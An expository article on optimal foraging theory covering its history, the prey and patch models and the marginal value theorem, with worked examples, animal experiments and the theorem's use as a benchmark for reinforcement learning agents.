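# Optimal foraging theory as a standard for animal and artificial agents: rate maximisation and its limits

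## What optimal foraging theory claims and where it came from

Optimal foraging theory is a family of mathematical models in behavioural ecology, the branch of biology that explains animal behaviour by its consequences for survival and reproduction. A modeller describes an animal's feeding environment and calculates how the animal should search for and gather food to do as well as possible by some stated measure. Biologists then compare the result with what real animals do. Little of the mathematics is specific to animals, and researchers who train artificial agents now use the same calculations to assess how well their agents perform.

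A bird eating berries from a bush faces most of the problems that the theory covers. It finds the first berries quickly, but each one takes longer to find as the bush thins out. A bush across the field may still be full, but the bird eats nothing on the way there, so it must decide how long to stay where it is. It must also decide whether the small, hard berries are worth picking, which kinds of bush to visit and, once it leaves, in what direction and how fast to fly. Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov (1977), in *Optimal foraging*, sorted nearly all the work done by then under these four problems: diet, choice of patch type, time spent in each patch, and movement. According to Stephens (2008), behavioural ecologists tend to see such decisions as a hierarchy, with the choice of habitat at the top and the choice of a single food item at the bottom.

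The bush is a *patch*, a place or source of resources that yields less as the forager uses it. *Travel time* is the time a forager spends getting from one patch to the next, during which it gains nothing. The *gain function* gives the total gained from a patch as a function of the time spent in it. Suppose the bird picks 10 berries in its first minute in a fresh bush, 6 in the second and 3 in the third. Its gain function then rises from 0 to 10, 16 and 19, more slowly each minute.

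Suppose also that the flight to the next bush takes two minutes. A bird that always leaves after one minute collects 10 berries every three minutes, or 3.3 a minute. Staying two minutes yields 16 berries every four minutes, or 4 a minute, and staying three yields 19 every five, or 3.8 a minute. These are *long-run rates*, meaning total gain divided by total time, including travel, over many patches. Two minutes is the best of the three *residence times* (how long the forager stays in a patch before leaving), because a bird that leaves sooner spends too much of its time flying and one that stays longer collects too few berries in the extra minute. The general solution is the marginal value theorem, the rule that a forager should leave a patch when its rate of gain there falls to the long-run rate.

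### Decision, currency and constraint

Every model of this kind makes three sorts of assumption, which Stephens (1990) sets out in *Foraging Theory: Up, Down, and Sideways*. The *decision* is whatever the forager controls, the *currency* is the quantity the modeller assumes the forager maximises, and the *constraints* are the limits the modeller takes as given on what the forager can do or know. For the bird in the example, the decision is how many minutes to spend at each bush, and the currency is berries per minute over the long run. The constraints are the two-minute flight, the falling yield of each bush, and the bird's inability to pick and fly at the same time.

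Biologists have studied two models far more than any others. In the prey model, also called the diet model, the forager decides how likely it is to attack each type of food it encounters. In the patch model, it decides how long to stay in each type of patch. Both models use the same currency, the long-term average rate of *net* energy intake (energy gained less energy spent). Their constraints are also similar. The forager meets prey or patches one at a time and at random, and it cannot look for the next one while it is busy with the last. The patch model adds mild conditions on the gain function, which must start at zero, rise at first, and eventually begin to bend down.

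Stephens's list of constraints also includes complete information, meaning that the forager recognises each type on sight and knows how much each is worth and how often each turns up. This restricts what the forager can usefully do, because it has no reason to sample an unfamiliar bush just to find out what is in it. The basic models therefore leave out exploration.

A prediction requires all three sorts of assumption. If the flight takes longer, or if the bird needs a fixed number of berries by nightfall and gains nothing from extra ones, the best residence time may change even though the bush is the same. For this reason Stephens regrets the name "optimal foraging", which readers easily take as a claim that there is a single best way to forage. The theory identifies the best decision only for a given currency under given constraints.

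The currency is the hardest of the three to justify. Natural selection favours *fitness*, which Pyke (2019), in the encyclopedia chapter *Optimal Foraging Theory*, explains as an individual's ability to contribute to the next generation. Ideally a modeller would count offspring. To do that for the bird in the example, a biologist would have to make some birds stay two minutes in every bush and others three, then see which raised more young. Pyke finds such an experiment hard even to imagine. Modellers therefore use a stand-in they can measure. *Optimality Explanations*, a paper in the philosophy of biology, describes this substitution as the usual practice in optimality models generally and gives average energy intake as its example.

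There are decent reasons for choosing energy per unit of time. Food fuels an animal's metabolism and reproduction, so other things being equal, more of it is better. Time matters because an animal often cannot court a mate, defend a territory or watch properly for predators while it feeds. An animal that feeds at a higher rate can eat more in the same time or finish sooner and do something else. In *Rate currencies and the foraging starling*, Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) put this argument in economic terms, saying that maximising the long-term rate is consistent with minimising the loss of alternative opportunities.

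Energy per unit of time is best treated as a first guess at what a forager maximises, and how well it holds depends on the animal. Pyke's favourable case is a nectar feeder, such as a hummingbird, that does little else while it feeds and runs no great risk of being eaten. Nectar is essentially just energy, so energy per minute seems a fair measure of what the bird gains from a flower. This currency makes much less sense for an animal whose foods differ in nutrients or contain toxins, or whose richest feeding grounds are also the most dangerous. For such cases biologists have tried other currencies, including combinations of nutrients and the chance of gathering enough food to survive a night or a winter.

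### From 1966 to 1986

The theory dates from 1966, when the journal *American Naturalist* published two papers back to back, one by J. M. Emlen and the other by Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka. Though they differed in detail, both proposed that animals are choosy about prey because they have evolved a tendency to maximise the net energy they gain per unit of feeding time. In *A Brief History of Optimal Foraging Ecology*, Schoener considers this proposal new and takes its simultaneous publication as a sign that ecologists were as ready to receive the idea as to invent it.

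Pianka (1988), looking back on his much-cited paper with MacArthur in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that foraging theory "literally did not exist in 1965". Pianka had arrived at Princeton as a postdoctoral researcher just after MacArthur moved there, and the two discussed the problem over the autumn and winter. Pianka credits MacArthur with the ideas and claims little beyond proposing the table that summarised the results. Their best-known prediction is that an animal should accept a wide range of foods when food is scarce and a narrow range when it is plentiful. They also argued that a forager can be more specialised in large patches than in small ones, because it spends less time travelling per item eaten.

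The answer to when a forager should leave a patch came a few years later. In the winter of 1971 the ecologist Gordon Orians gave a class a lecture on optimal foraging. Eric Charnov and Orians call it "rather disorganized and poorly conceived" in *Optimal Foraging* (2006), a text from 1973 that a university repository later put online. The lecture's failings led to a seminar of four people, who worked out the basic models over two academic terms. Charnov was mainly responsible for the mathematics, and Orians supplied more of the biology. Charnov's doctoral thesis at the University of Washington followed in 1973, under the same title as the joint text. In 1976 he published two papers, one on how a mantis should choose which prey to attack and the other on the marginal value theorem. John Krebs, J. C. Ryan and Charnov had already tested the patch model in an aviary experiment with chickadees,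 published in 1974.

Graham Pyke came to the subject independently, on a field course in Costa Rica in February 1972, after noticing how little anyone had written about why animals forage as they do. The 1977 review that Pyke wrote with Ronald Pulliam and Charnov was the first to cover both the models and the tests of their predictions. Pyke and colleagues concluded that the available data supported the simple models reasonably well, but that the models would need a good deal of modification, especially where the right currency was more complicated than energy. Pyke (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, described the review's stance as "proselytizing" and thought it might have contributed to the growing interest in the theory. The review had by then been cited more than 425 times, but Pyke still thought it was too early to judge how useful the approach was.

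David Stephens and John Krebs brought the field together in their 1986 book *Foraging Theory*, which presented the basic models of rate maximisation, reviewed the evidence for and against them, and answered critics of optimality modelling. The book also marked a change in what people wanted from the theory. Many early theorists had hoped that a good account of feeding would help to explain how predator and prey populations rise and fall, and which species can live together. *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* criticises Stephens and Krebs for treating foraging almost entirely as a matter of behaviour, with little attention to its ecological setting and none to its ecological effects. This narrower version, in which one forager makes decisions in an environment the modeller has fully specified, is also the easiest to implement on a computer.

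### A hypothesis about animals and a yardstick for agents

When biologists compare an animal with the optimum, they are testing a hypothesis about what evolution has produced. In *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*, Pierce and Ollason (1987) state clearly the hypothesis that natural selection has shaped foraging behaviour, so strategies that maximise fitness will exist in nature. This hypothesis assumes that selection has pushed the population towards the best strategy and that other influences, such as random drift in gene frequencies, have been too weak to push it away. Biologists and philosophers have long disputed how much of this a modeller may assume.

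An engineer who compares a program with the optimum has chosen the program's goal, so the optimum can serve as a standard. The gap between the program's performance and the optimum measures how much the program loses.

A departure from the calculated optimum means different things for an animal and a program. Suppose that a real bird, in the bushes of the earlier example, stays three minutes where the calculation gives two. Something in the model is wrong for that bird, and the biologist has to find out what. Perhaps hawks hunt over the open field, so each crossing is dangerous as well as taking two minutes, and the bird is better off crossing less often. Now suppose that a program whose only task is to collect as many berries per minute as possible also stays three minutes. It gets 3.8 berries a minute instead of the possible 4, a loss of 5 per cent. Its goal is known, so if the engineer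 has described the bushes correctly, the loss is due to a fault in the program.

The two uses are easily confused. Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil, in *A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem*, recommend the theorem as a benchmark for real animals. They infer that an animal that departs from it is foraging sub-optimally, so other factors must be influencing it. But if those factors include hawks, a bird that is sub-optimal by the modeller's chosen measure may be doing very well by the measure that selection favours.

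Most of the artificial foragers that researchers have compared with the optimum use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves by trial and error. After each step the program receives a *reward*, a number that the designer has tied to the program's goal. It learns a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) built a small two-dimensional game with two patches. An agent inside a patch earns a reward that starts at about 30 and shrinks by roughly 1 per cent with every step it stays, while an agent outside both patches earns nothing. The running total of these rewards is the gain function. Agents move one square per step, so the distance between the patches is also the travel time. From these quantities the researchers could calculate the best number of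 steps to spend in a patch without observing any agent.

Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, used a similar arrangement in a simulated three-dimensional world, where each patch refills as soon as the agent enters the other one. They say the problem is convenient to study partly because it has a known optimal solution. One complication was that their agents, like most reinforcement learning agents, had a *discount factor*, a number below one that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.995, which Fonseca and colleagues gave one of their agents, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 61 per cent of its full value.

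An agent trained on discounted rewards is trying to maximise their discounted sum, which is different from maximising its long-run rate of reward. Because the agent must travel to reach a fresh patch, discounting makes the rewards there worth less than those it can have at once. The best policy for the discounted task is therefore to stay longer than the marginal value theorem prescribes, so an agent could learn its task perfectly and still appear to overstay. For this reason, Wispinski and colleagues compared their agents with both the original theorem and a version they had adjusted for discounting.

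## Long-run rate, the cost of time and the choice of food

The bushes in the earlier example were all alike, so dividing 16 berries by four minutes was enough to give the bird's rate. Real bushes differ, and so do the flights between them, which means that a definition of the long-run rate needs averages. Call one round of the forager's task a *cycle*: the bird flies to a bush, feeds there and leaves. If G is the gain from one cycle and T is the time the cycle takes, the long-run rate is

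R = E[G] / E[T]

where E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that might happen, with likelier outcomes counting for more.

We divide one average by the other because the forager repeats the cycle many times. After n cycles it has gained roughly n × E[G] in a total time of roughly n × E[T], and the n cancels. Lucky and unlucky cycles even out as n grows, so total gain divided by total time approaches R. Cressman, Křivan and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Methods for Functional Response and Optimal Foraging Behavior*, take this result from renewal theory, the branch of probability theory for processes that keep starting afresh. In each cycle of their simplest model, the predator searches one small plot of ground and eats whatever it finds there and decides to attack. They assume that it takes too few prey to change its chances in the next plot. If a forager strips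 its whole range of food, or has time for only a handful of cycles, the argument no longer applies.

### The price of time

Staying longer in a bush changes both the gain and the time, which makes the ratio awkward to maximise directly. There is an equivalent problem without a ratio. Let R* be the best long-run rate that any policy can attain. Every policy then satisfies E[G] / E[T] ≤ R*, and multiplying through by E[T] gives

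E[G] − R* × E[T] ≤ 0

with equality only for a policy that attains R*. The policy with the highest rate is therefore also the one that maximises gain minus R* times the time used. In effect the forager pays R* for every unit of time, because that is what the time would earn in its best use. This price is the *opportunity cost of time*. It applies to all the time an option takes up, as Bateson and Kacelnik stress, including any wait before the forager can choose again.

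For the bird in the bushes, R* is 4 berries a minute. A one-minute stay yields 10 berries but takes three minutes, including the flight. At R*, three minutes are worth 12 berries, so the net gain is −2. A two-minute stay gives 16 − 16 = 0. A three-minute stay gives 19 − 20 = −1, because the third minute in the bush adds only 3 berries and a minute is worth 4. Two minutes is therefore the best stay, as before.

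However, nobody knows R* before finding the best policy. *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* gets round this by guessing a rate, finding the policy that would be best if time were valued at that rate, and calculating the rate that policy actually earns. The guess is right when the two rates match. Suppose the first guess for the bird is 2 berries a minute. If time is valued at that rate, the three-minute stay is best (19 − 10 = 9, against 8 for two minutes and 4 for one). But a bird that stays three minutes earns 3.8 a minute. With 3.8 as the next guess, the two-minute stay is best, and it earns 4. The two-minute stay is still best at 4, so R* is 4 berries a minute.

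### Two ways to average a rate

Suppose a forager chooses repeatedly between two foods. The first gives one unit after 10 seconds. The second gives one unit after either 2 or 20 seconds, with equal chance, which averages 11 seconds. The second food's long-run rate is therefore 1/11, or about 0.091 units a second, compared with 0.100 for the first.

Another method is to calculate a rate for each item separately and average those rates. The first food still scores 0.100, but the second scores the average of 1/2 and 1/20, which is 0.275, so it looks nearly three times as good. This average gives a quick item and a slow item equal weight, although the forager spends ten times as long on the slow one. The two methods agree when every item takes the same time, but they can differ enormously when a few items take almost no time.

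In 1981 the ecologists Templeton and Lawlor accused foraging theorists of a "fallacy of the averages". The average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages, and they concluded that foragers ought to maximise the average of the ratios. Two replies appeared the next year, one titled "The fallacy of the fallacy of the averages". The critics objected that the average of ratios has no obvious link to fitness. As Bateson and Kacelnik put it, this way of averaging ignores the opportunities a forager loses while it waits for a slow item.

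The critics were right about the theory. The two quantities differ mathematically, but that is no reason to prefer either. For a forager that repeats its choice many times, the total food gained depends on the ratio of averages. If the forager in the example had only five seconds left to feed, it would get nothing from the first food and have an even chance of getting something from the second. But that is a different problem, and the long-run rate is not the right currency for it.

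### What starlings do

In classical rate-maximising models, variability itself has no effect on preference, because only the expected gain and the expected time enter the ratio (Bateson and Kacelnik, 1995). Yet in an earlier experiment that Bateson and Kacelnik describe, starlings strongly preferred five units of food after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds to five units after a fixed 20 seconds. The variable option took 31.5 seconds on average, so the birds were choosing the lower long-run rate. Other theories could also explain a preference for variable delays, and Bateson and Kacelnik designed their 1996 experiments so that each way of averaging gave a different number.

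Bateson and Kacelnik gave each of six starlings two keys to peck, lit in different colours. A peck started a delay, followed by food and then a 40-second pause before the next trial. One key, the standard, always offered the same terms, while a computer adjusted the terms on the other. In every block of ten trials, eight trials with a single lit key gave the bird equal experience of both options, and two let it choose. The adjustable option improved by one second or one unit of food if the bird chose the standard both times, and got worse by the same step if the bird chose the adjustable option both times. The adjustments settled at the fixed offer that the bird treated as equal to the standard. To check the method, Bateson and Kacelnik began with a standard of five units after exactly 20 seconds, and the adjustable delay settled at 21.8 seconds on average.

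They then had the standard deliver five units after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds, with equal probability. A bird that maximises the long-run rate should treat this as equal to a fixed delay of 31.5 seconds. For a bird that averages ratios, the equivalent delay is 20.7 seconds if it counts the whole trial, 8.5 if it counts the delay and the feeding, and 4.8 if it counts only the delay. The birds settled at 5.6 seconds on average, which differed significantly from every prediction except 4.8.

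A companion test adjusted the amount of food instead, but it failed because four of the six birds kept choosing the variable standard however much food the other key offered. Bateson and Kacelnik suspected that the matching amount, about 21 units, was more than a starling could eat at once. They tried again with a standard of two units after 5 or 20 seconds, against an adjustable amount after 20 seconds. Maximising the long-run rate predicts a match at 3.2 units or fewer, and averaging ratios over the delay alone predicts 5. The birds settled at 4.25. Six birds are too few to say much about the gap between 4.25 and 5, but in both experiments the starlings' choices were far from what maximising the long-run rate predicts.

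The starlings departed from the theory by averaging ratios and by ignoring the 40-second pause. The pause is perhaps easier to explain. Starlings respond to travel time in patch experiments, where the journey falls between the decision to leave and the next food. Here the pause came after the food. Bateson and Kacelnik suggest that wild birds never have to wait after eating before they can decide again, and so may have evolved to count only the time between a decision and its reward. They call this an untested proposition.

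The averaging of ratios is harder to explain. A bird that remembered only its latest experience of each key would have pushed the adjustable delay up towards 60.5 seconds, but these birds did not. Starlings also seem to remember the delays themselves, not just a single rate for each item, because they peck fastest at about the time food is due. Bateson and Kacelnik see no obvious advantage in the rule. They suggest that it does little harm in nature, where hardly any food may take as little time as the shortest laboratory delays, so both calculations usually favour the same choice. The result may not hold for every forager. Stephens reports that honeybees will pass up an immediate gain for a larger long-term one, as rate maximising requires.

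When programs are meant to maximise total gain over a long run, an engineer who scores them by averaging their rates in individual patches could rank a worse program above a better one.

### Which foods to accept

A price on time also settles which foods are worth eating. In the prey model every type of food has an energy value e and a *handling time* h, which is the time a forager needs to pursue, subdue and eat one item and during which it cannot search. While searching, the forager meets each type at a rate of λ items per second. Its decision is q, the probability that it takes an item of that type when it meets one. For each second of search, then, it gains λqe from each type on average and spends λqh seconds handling it. Adding up over all the types gives the long-run rate:

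R = (sum of λqe) / (1 + sum of λqh)

To see whether one particular type belongs in the diet, let A and B be the top and bottom of this fraction with that type left out. A/B is the rate the forager can get without it. Putting the type back gives

R = (A + λqe) / (B + λqh)

which is a weighted average of A/B and e/h, where the weights are the times the forager spends on each. Mixing in the new type therefore raises the rate if e/h is greater than A/B and lowers it if e/h is smaller. Taking more of the type only moves the rate further in the same direction. So the forager should take every item of the type or none at all, and q is always one or zero.

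The ratio e/h is the *profitability* of a type. A forager gets the best diet by taking the most profitable type and adding others in order of profitability, stopping before the first type whose profitability does not exceed the rate obtainable from those above it. A type's abundance affects how much the rate changes when the forager adds that type, but not whether the rate rises or falls. Whether a forager should eat a poor food therefore does not depend on how common that food is.

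Suppose type 1 gives 10 units and takes 10 seconds to handle, while type 2 gives 3 units and takes 6 seconds. Their profitabilities are 1 and 0.5 units per second. A forager that eats only type 1 gains 10λ / (1 + 10λ) units per second, where λ is its encounter rate with type 1. This rate exceeds type 2's profitability of 0.5 when the forager encounters type 1 more than once per 10 seconds of search (λ > 0.1). The table gives the long-run rate, in units per second, at three encounter rates.

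| Search time per type 1 item | Type 1 only | Both types, type 2 every 10 seconds of search | Both types, type 2 every second of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.333 | 0.381 | 0.467 |
| 10 seconds | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 seconds | 0.667 | 0.639 | 0.556 |

In the bottom row, accepting type 2 lowers the forager's rate of gain, and lowers it more when type 2 is common. At 0.667 units a second, the forager would otherwise gain an average of 4 units in the six seconds it spends handling a type 2 item, which yields only 3. In the middle row the choice makes no difference, and Cressman and colleagues note that at exactly this point any probability of taking type 2 is optimal.

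Ranking by profitability depends on the forager meeting items one at a time. *Predators feeding on behaviourally responsive prey*, by Lima, Mitchell and Roth, also considers a predator that meets prey in pairs and can catch only one of each pair. In its example, the small prey is worth 1 unit and takes 1 unit of time, while the large prey is worth 2 and takes 4, so the small prey is more profitable. But handling uses time in which the predator could gain food at the long-run rate R, so the net value is 1 − R for the small prey and 2 − 4R for the large one. The large prey is therefore the better catch when R is below one third, which happens when food is scarce enough that the predator meets fewer than one pair per two units of search time.

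### Tests of the prey model

The best-known test of the model is *Optimal prey selection in the great tit (Parus major)* (Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues, 1977). It gave five captive great tits two kinds of prey, both made from mealworms, one profitable and one unprofitable. The prey came past on a conveyor belt, so the experimenters could set how often a bird met each kind. When both kinds were scarce, the birds took either. When the profitable kind came more often, they ignored the unprofitable kind, however often it came past. This is the model's most striking success, since one might expect birds to eat more of a food that has become common. However, the all-or-nothing rule requires the birds to switch in a single step, and they did not.

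Great tits did less well in a later version of the experiment. Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, sent the two kinds of mealworm along the belt in random order, so that a bird could not predict its next item, and tried four encounter rates. In 95 per cent of cases the birds took the more profitable prey when they met it. When that prey was scarcer than the critical value, the birds' consumption of the poorer kind did not differ significantly from always attacking it in 77 per cent of cases. When the better prey was more common than the critical value, it did differ significantly in 67 per cent of cases.

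The last figure overstates the model's success. The model predicts that a bird will take none of the poorer prey above the critical value, but a bird could count among the 67 per cent by taking noticeably less than all of it. The birds' diets shifted in the predicted direction, but no bird ever dropped the poorer prey completely.

The prey and patch models have a much better record on qualitative predictions than on quantitative ones. Stephens describes a tabulation, made with Krebs, of 125 studies of the models, only 11 of which showed a clear quantitative fit. About 64 per cent of the studies had not set out to test a quantitative prediction, but even if all 11 successes came from the 45 or so that had, only about a quarter of those succeeded. Gray, one of the theory's harshest critics, counted a preference for more profitable prey in over 75 per cent of the relevant studies, but dismissed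 the prediction as trivially obvious. Schoener replied that before foraging theory, ecologists had mostly argued about whether animals were selective at all. Results are mixed on the other main prediction, that a food's own abundance does not affect whether an animal eats it, though Stephens thinks the better studies tend to support it.

Field tests are also difficult because the biologist has to know what counts as a type of prey and how often the animal meets it. In 1977 John Goss-Custard published an apparently successful test, using redshanks (wading birds) feeding on worms at 16 mudflats. The birds took small worms often only where large ones were scarce, and a simulation suggested that this maximised their intake. Goss-Custard, Whitt and colleagues reanalysed the same observations in *Foraging by Common Redshanks Tringa totanus on the Polychaete Worms* (2026), splitting the 16 site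 averages into 107 daily ones and allowing for season, tide and temperature.

The original analysis had treated two species of worm, the ragworm and the catworm, as a single food supply. In the new analysis, the birds' intake fell as catworms became more numerous, although more food should have raised it. Catworms eat ragworms, and Goss-Custard and colleagues suggest that ragworms retreat deeper into the mud when catworms are about, beyond the reach of a redshank's four-centimetre bill. This explanation is still a hypothesis. The new analysis does not settle whether redshanks maximise their rate of intake, but the original field study can no longer be counted as evidence that they do.

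Prey that can hide or flee may be a problem for the model more generally. According to Lima and colleagues, a 2001 review by Sih and Christensen found that the theory explains at least the basics of diet choice in many kinds of predator, though perhaps not in those that hunt mobile prey. This difference is to be expected, because what a predator eats is a fair record of what it chose only if the prey stay where they are, as mussels do. When prey can escape, the diet also depends on which prey the predator manages to find and catch, and a biologist who looks only at the diet can mistake a failure to catch prey for a decision to ignore it.

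### Why foragers take some of the poorer food

A forager shows a *partial preference* when it takes a type of food on some encounters and passes it up on others. The prey model allows this only at the exact threshold, yet most foragers do it. Krebs and colleagues thought that their great tits were sampling the poorer prey to find out how common and how profitable each kind was, which a forager with complete information would not need to do.

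Foragers can also misidentify what they see. Getty and Krebs, in *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, treat the search for camouflaged prey as a problem of signal detection. If good and bad items look alike, no rule can accept all the good ones and reject all the bad ones. The best a forager can do is attack whatever looks enough like good prey, which gives a probability of attack between zero and one. That probability should shift as the mix of prey changes. Great tits shifted in the predicted direction but with a lag, and their behaviour suited the average conditions over a span of hours that reached back into the previous day.

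Partial preferences can arise even when a forager follows the all-or-nothing rule every time. Suppose type 1 in the earlier example turns up about once every 10 seconds of search, and the forager's estimate of that rate wavers a little. The forager takes type 2 only when its estimate is low, so over a day it takes some type 2 items and leaves others. Stephens regards the all-or-nothing prediction as very fragile because any variability in the forager's choices is enough to destroy it.

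In other cases a mixed diet is the best policy because the model's constraints are wrong for the animal. Foods may supply different nutrients, a bulky food may fill the gut, or prey may react to the predator. In the models of Lima and colleagues, prey become more watchful the more often the predator attacks their type, and watchful prey are more likely to escape. When the predator meets prey in mixed pairs, it often does best to spread its attacks so that neither type becomes too wary. When it meets them one at a time, it should drop the poorer type only once the better type is more common than the classical model predicts. If the predator must also spend time stalking, partial preferences can be optimal over a wide range of conditions, and the predator may even do best to prefer the nominally less profitable type.

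These explanations are hard to distinguish using diet records alone, because under each one the forager eats some of the poorer food. Near the threshold, the choice also has very little effect on the rate. If type 1 turns up every 8 seconds of search and type 2 every 10, a forager does best by ignoring type 2, earning 0.556 units a second. If it takes every type 2 item it meets, it earns 0.544, about 2 per cent less. Natural selection would act only weakly on a difference that small, and an engineer who counted a program's wrong choices instead of measuring how much they lowered its rate would judge it far too harshly.

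## When to leave a depleting patch

In the prey model, every item has a fixed value and a fixed handling time. A patch has neither, because the forager's gain depends on how long it stays. R* also determines when the forager should leave. By the marginal value theorem, it should go once its rate of gain in the patch falls to R*. "Marginal" has its economic meaning here, since the forager compares R* with the rate of gain from staying a moment longer, regardless of how much it has already gained in the patch.

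### Deriving the theorem

Suppose first that all patches are identical. Let T now stand for the residence time alone, t for the travel time and g(T) for the gain function. Each cycle yields g(T) and takes T + t, so the long-run rate is

R(T) = g(T) / (T + t)

To find the residence time that makes this as large as possible, differentiate with respect to T and set the result to zero. That gives

g′(T) × (T + t) − g(T) = 0

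where g′(T) is the slope of the gain function, or the rate of gain at the moment T. Rearranging,

g′(T) = g(T) / (T + t)

The left side is the patch's current rate of yield. The right side is the long-run rate of a forager that always leaves at this point. At the best residence time, both equal R*. Before then, the current rate is above the average for the cycle so far, so staying longer raises the average, while staying past that time lowers it.

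Dunning (1990), in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, quotes Charnov's rule that a forager should leave a patch when its intake falls to the "average capture rate for the habitat". This average has to include travel time between patches, though the phrase could be read as covering only feeding time. Where yields fall steadily, the current yield is always below the average for the patch so far, so a forager that ignored travel time would leave every patch as soon as it arrived.

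A graph gives the same result. Time is on the horizontal axis and gain is on the vertical axis, and the gain function is a curve that rises from the origin with a decreasing slope. A straight line from the point on the horizontal axis a distance t (the travel time) to the left of the origin to the curve at residence time T has a slope of g(T) / (T + t), which is the long-run rate for that residence time. The steepest such line that still touches the curve is a tangent. Its slope is R*, and it touches the curve at the best residence time.

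Now suppose that there are several types of patch, which the forager recognises on arrival. Each type has its own gain function g, its own residence time T and a share p of all the patches. If t is the average travel time, the long-run rate is

R = (sum of p × g(T)) / (t + sum of p × T)

Charnov's own equation also subtracts the energy spent on searching and travelling. Fonseca and colleagues follow Charnov in holding all the residence times but one fixed and differentiating with respect to that one. The price of time gives the answer more quickly. The best policy maximises gain minus R* times the time used, which here is

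sum of p × (g(T) − R* × T) − R* × t

Each residence time appears in only one term of the sum, so the forager can choose each one separately. In every type of patch it uses, it should stay until g′(T) = R*. If g(T) − R* × T never rises above zero for some type, the forager should leave patches of that type at once.

Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013) point out in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* that when patches differ, the drawing alone no longer gives the optimal residence times. One must first know R*, which can be found, for instance, by guessing a rate and checking it. The residence time for each patch type is then the time at which a line with slope R* just touches that type's gain function.

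Stephens stresses that the theorem is a mathematical condition, not a rule for deciding when to leave. A forager can meet the condition without measuring its rate of gain and comparing it with an average. If patches of each type are always the same, it can stay in each type for the right length of time.

### What the theorem assumes

The forager must already know the averages on which R* depends, and these must stay constant. Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2024), in *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem*, call these requirements strict and unrealistic. When food is late, a real forager often cannot tell whether it has been unlucky or the patch has become worse.

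The marginal value theorem assumes that returns diminish smoothly. A predator that catches whole prey gains food in steps, so the slope of its actual gain function is nearly always zero and the theorem cannot apply to it. Modellers therefore use the expected gain, which is smooth. *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* objects that this solves the mathematical problem without giving the forager a rule to follow, which matters most in patches with only a few items.

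A patch may also yield food at a steady rate as it depletes. A hummingbird at a large artificial feeder gets nectar at the same rate until the feeder is empty. Dunning adds that an animal that never covers the same ground twice may find food at a constant rate until it has searched the whole patch. In data on wild kestrels, hunting success was steady for most of a bout and dropped only at the end.

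Returns can diminish even when the patch does not run out. Schlender, Rieger and Eggert (2025), in *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions*, treated a German supermarket as a patch and fitted a gain function that levels off to data reported by 61 shoppers. One shopper barely depletes the stock, but each further item is worth less to someone who already has most of what they need. The study assumed that every shopper stayed for the optimal time, so it bears on the shape of the gain function but does not test whether people leave at the optimal time.

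The forager must encounter patches at random and visit many of them. Tits that search one pine cone after another probably meet these conditions. Hummingbirds and sparrows at artificial feeders often do not, because they tend to stay at one feeder for a whole bout even when the experimenter provides others.

The model also leaves out return visits to depleted patches. Pyke lists among its implicit assumptions that a forager does not cross its own path between patches. Dunning seems to say the opposite, that the theorem assumes random search, with a return to an old patch as likely as a move to a new one. The derivation only requires each patch to offer the gain function that the forager expects of its type, which a depleted patch does not do unless it has regrown.

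Travel time must not depend on how long the forager stays in a patch, although the best residence time does depend on travel time. A bird that flies more slowly with a full load would break this assumption, because a longer stay would slow its next journey.

Like any calculation of a long-run rate, the theorem assumes that foraging continues indefinitely. It also assumes that the forager has no goal besides net gain, which is hard to arrange even in a laboratory. Webb and colleagues tested mice that ran between two ports dispensing sugar water, but the mice also groomed and explored on the way. The researchers therefore estimated each animal's travel time from its quickest trips, using the tenth percentile of the intervals between ports. If they had used the average interval, the theorem would have predicted longer stays.

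Dunning judges that birds most often violate two of these assumptions, random search and falling returns. The theorem is therefore easiest to apply to an artificial task in which a programmer has written the gain function and set the distances.

### A worked example

Take the patch in the game that Fonseca and colleagues built, where the yield starts at 30 units per step and falls by 1 per cent with each step the forager stays. Treating time as continuous, the yield after T steps is 30 × exp(−0.01T), where exp is the exponential function, and the gain function is

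g(T) = 3,000 × (1 − exp(−0.01T))

The patch therefore holds 3,000 units, and in each step the forager takes about 1 per cent of what is left. Setting the current yield equal to the long-run rate gives

30 × exp(−0.01T) = 3,000 × (1 − exp(−0.01T)) / (T + t)

Dividing both sides by 3,000 × exp(−0.01T) and multiplying by T + t leaves

exp(0.01T) = 1 + 0.01 × (T + t)

No simple formula gives T, but a computer finds it at once. The table shows the result for three travel times.

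| Travel time (steps) | Best residence time (steps) | Best long-run rate (units per step) | Share of the patch left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57 | 16.9 | 56% |
| 50 | 86 | 12.7 | 42% |
| 100 | 115 | 9.5 | 32% |

When travel takes five times as long, the best residence time only doubles. The initial yield of 30 units per step does not appear in the final equation, so the best residence time would be the same if every patch initially yielded 60 units per step or 3.

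### How much a mistimed departure costs

With a travel time of 50 steps, a forager that stays in a patch for 115 steps instead of the optimal 86 overstays by a third, but its long-run rate falls by only about 2 per cent, from 12.72 to 12.42 units per step. The 29 extra steps bring in about 320 units, while the same time at the maximum rate, R*, would bring in 369. The forager therefore falls 49 units short over a 165-step cycle, which would bring in about 2,100 units at R*.

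The loss is small because the yield equals R* at the best leaving time and falls only gradually after that. In this example, any stay between 71 and 103 steps earns at least 99 per cent of the maximum. Leaving early is somewhat worse than leaving late. A forager that leaves after 57 steps, 29 too soon, loses about 4 per cent, partly because it travels between patches more often.

The gain function determines how flat the optimum is. If a patch yields steadily for 86 steps and then nothing, staying until step 115 wastes 29 steps of a 165-step cycle and lowers the long-run rate by 18 per cent. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that a timing error is harmless without calculating how much it lowers the rate in that task.

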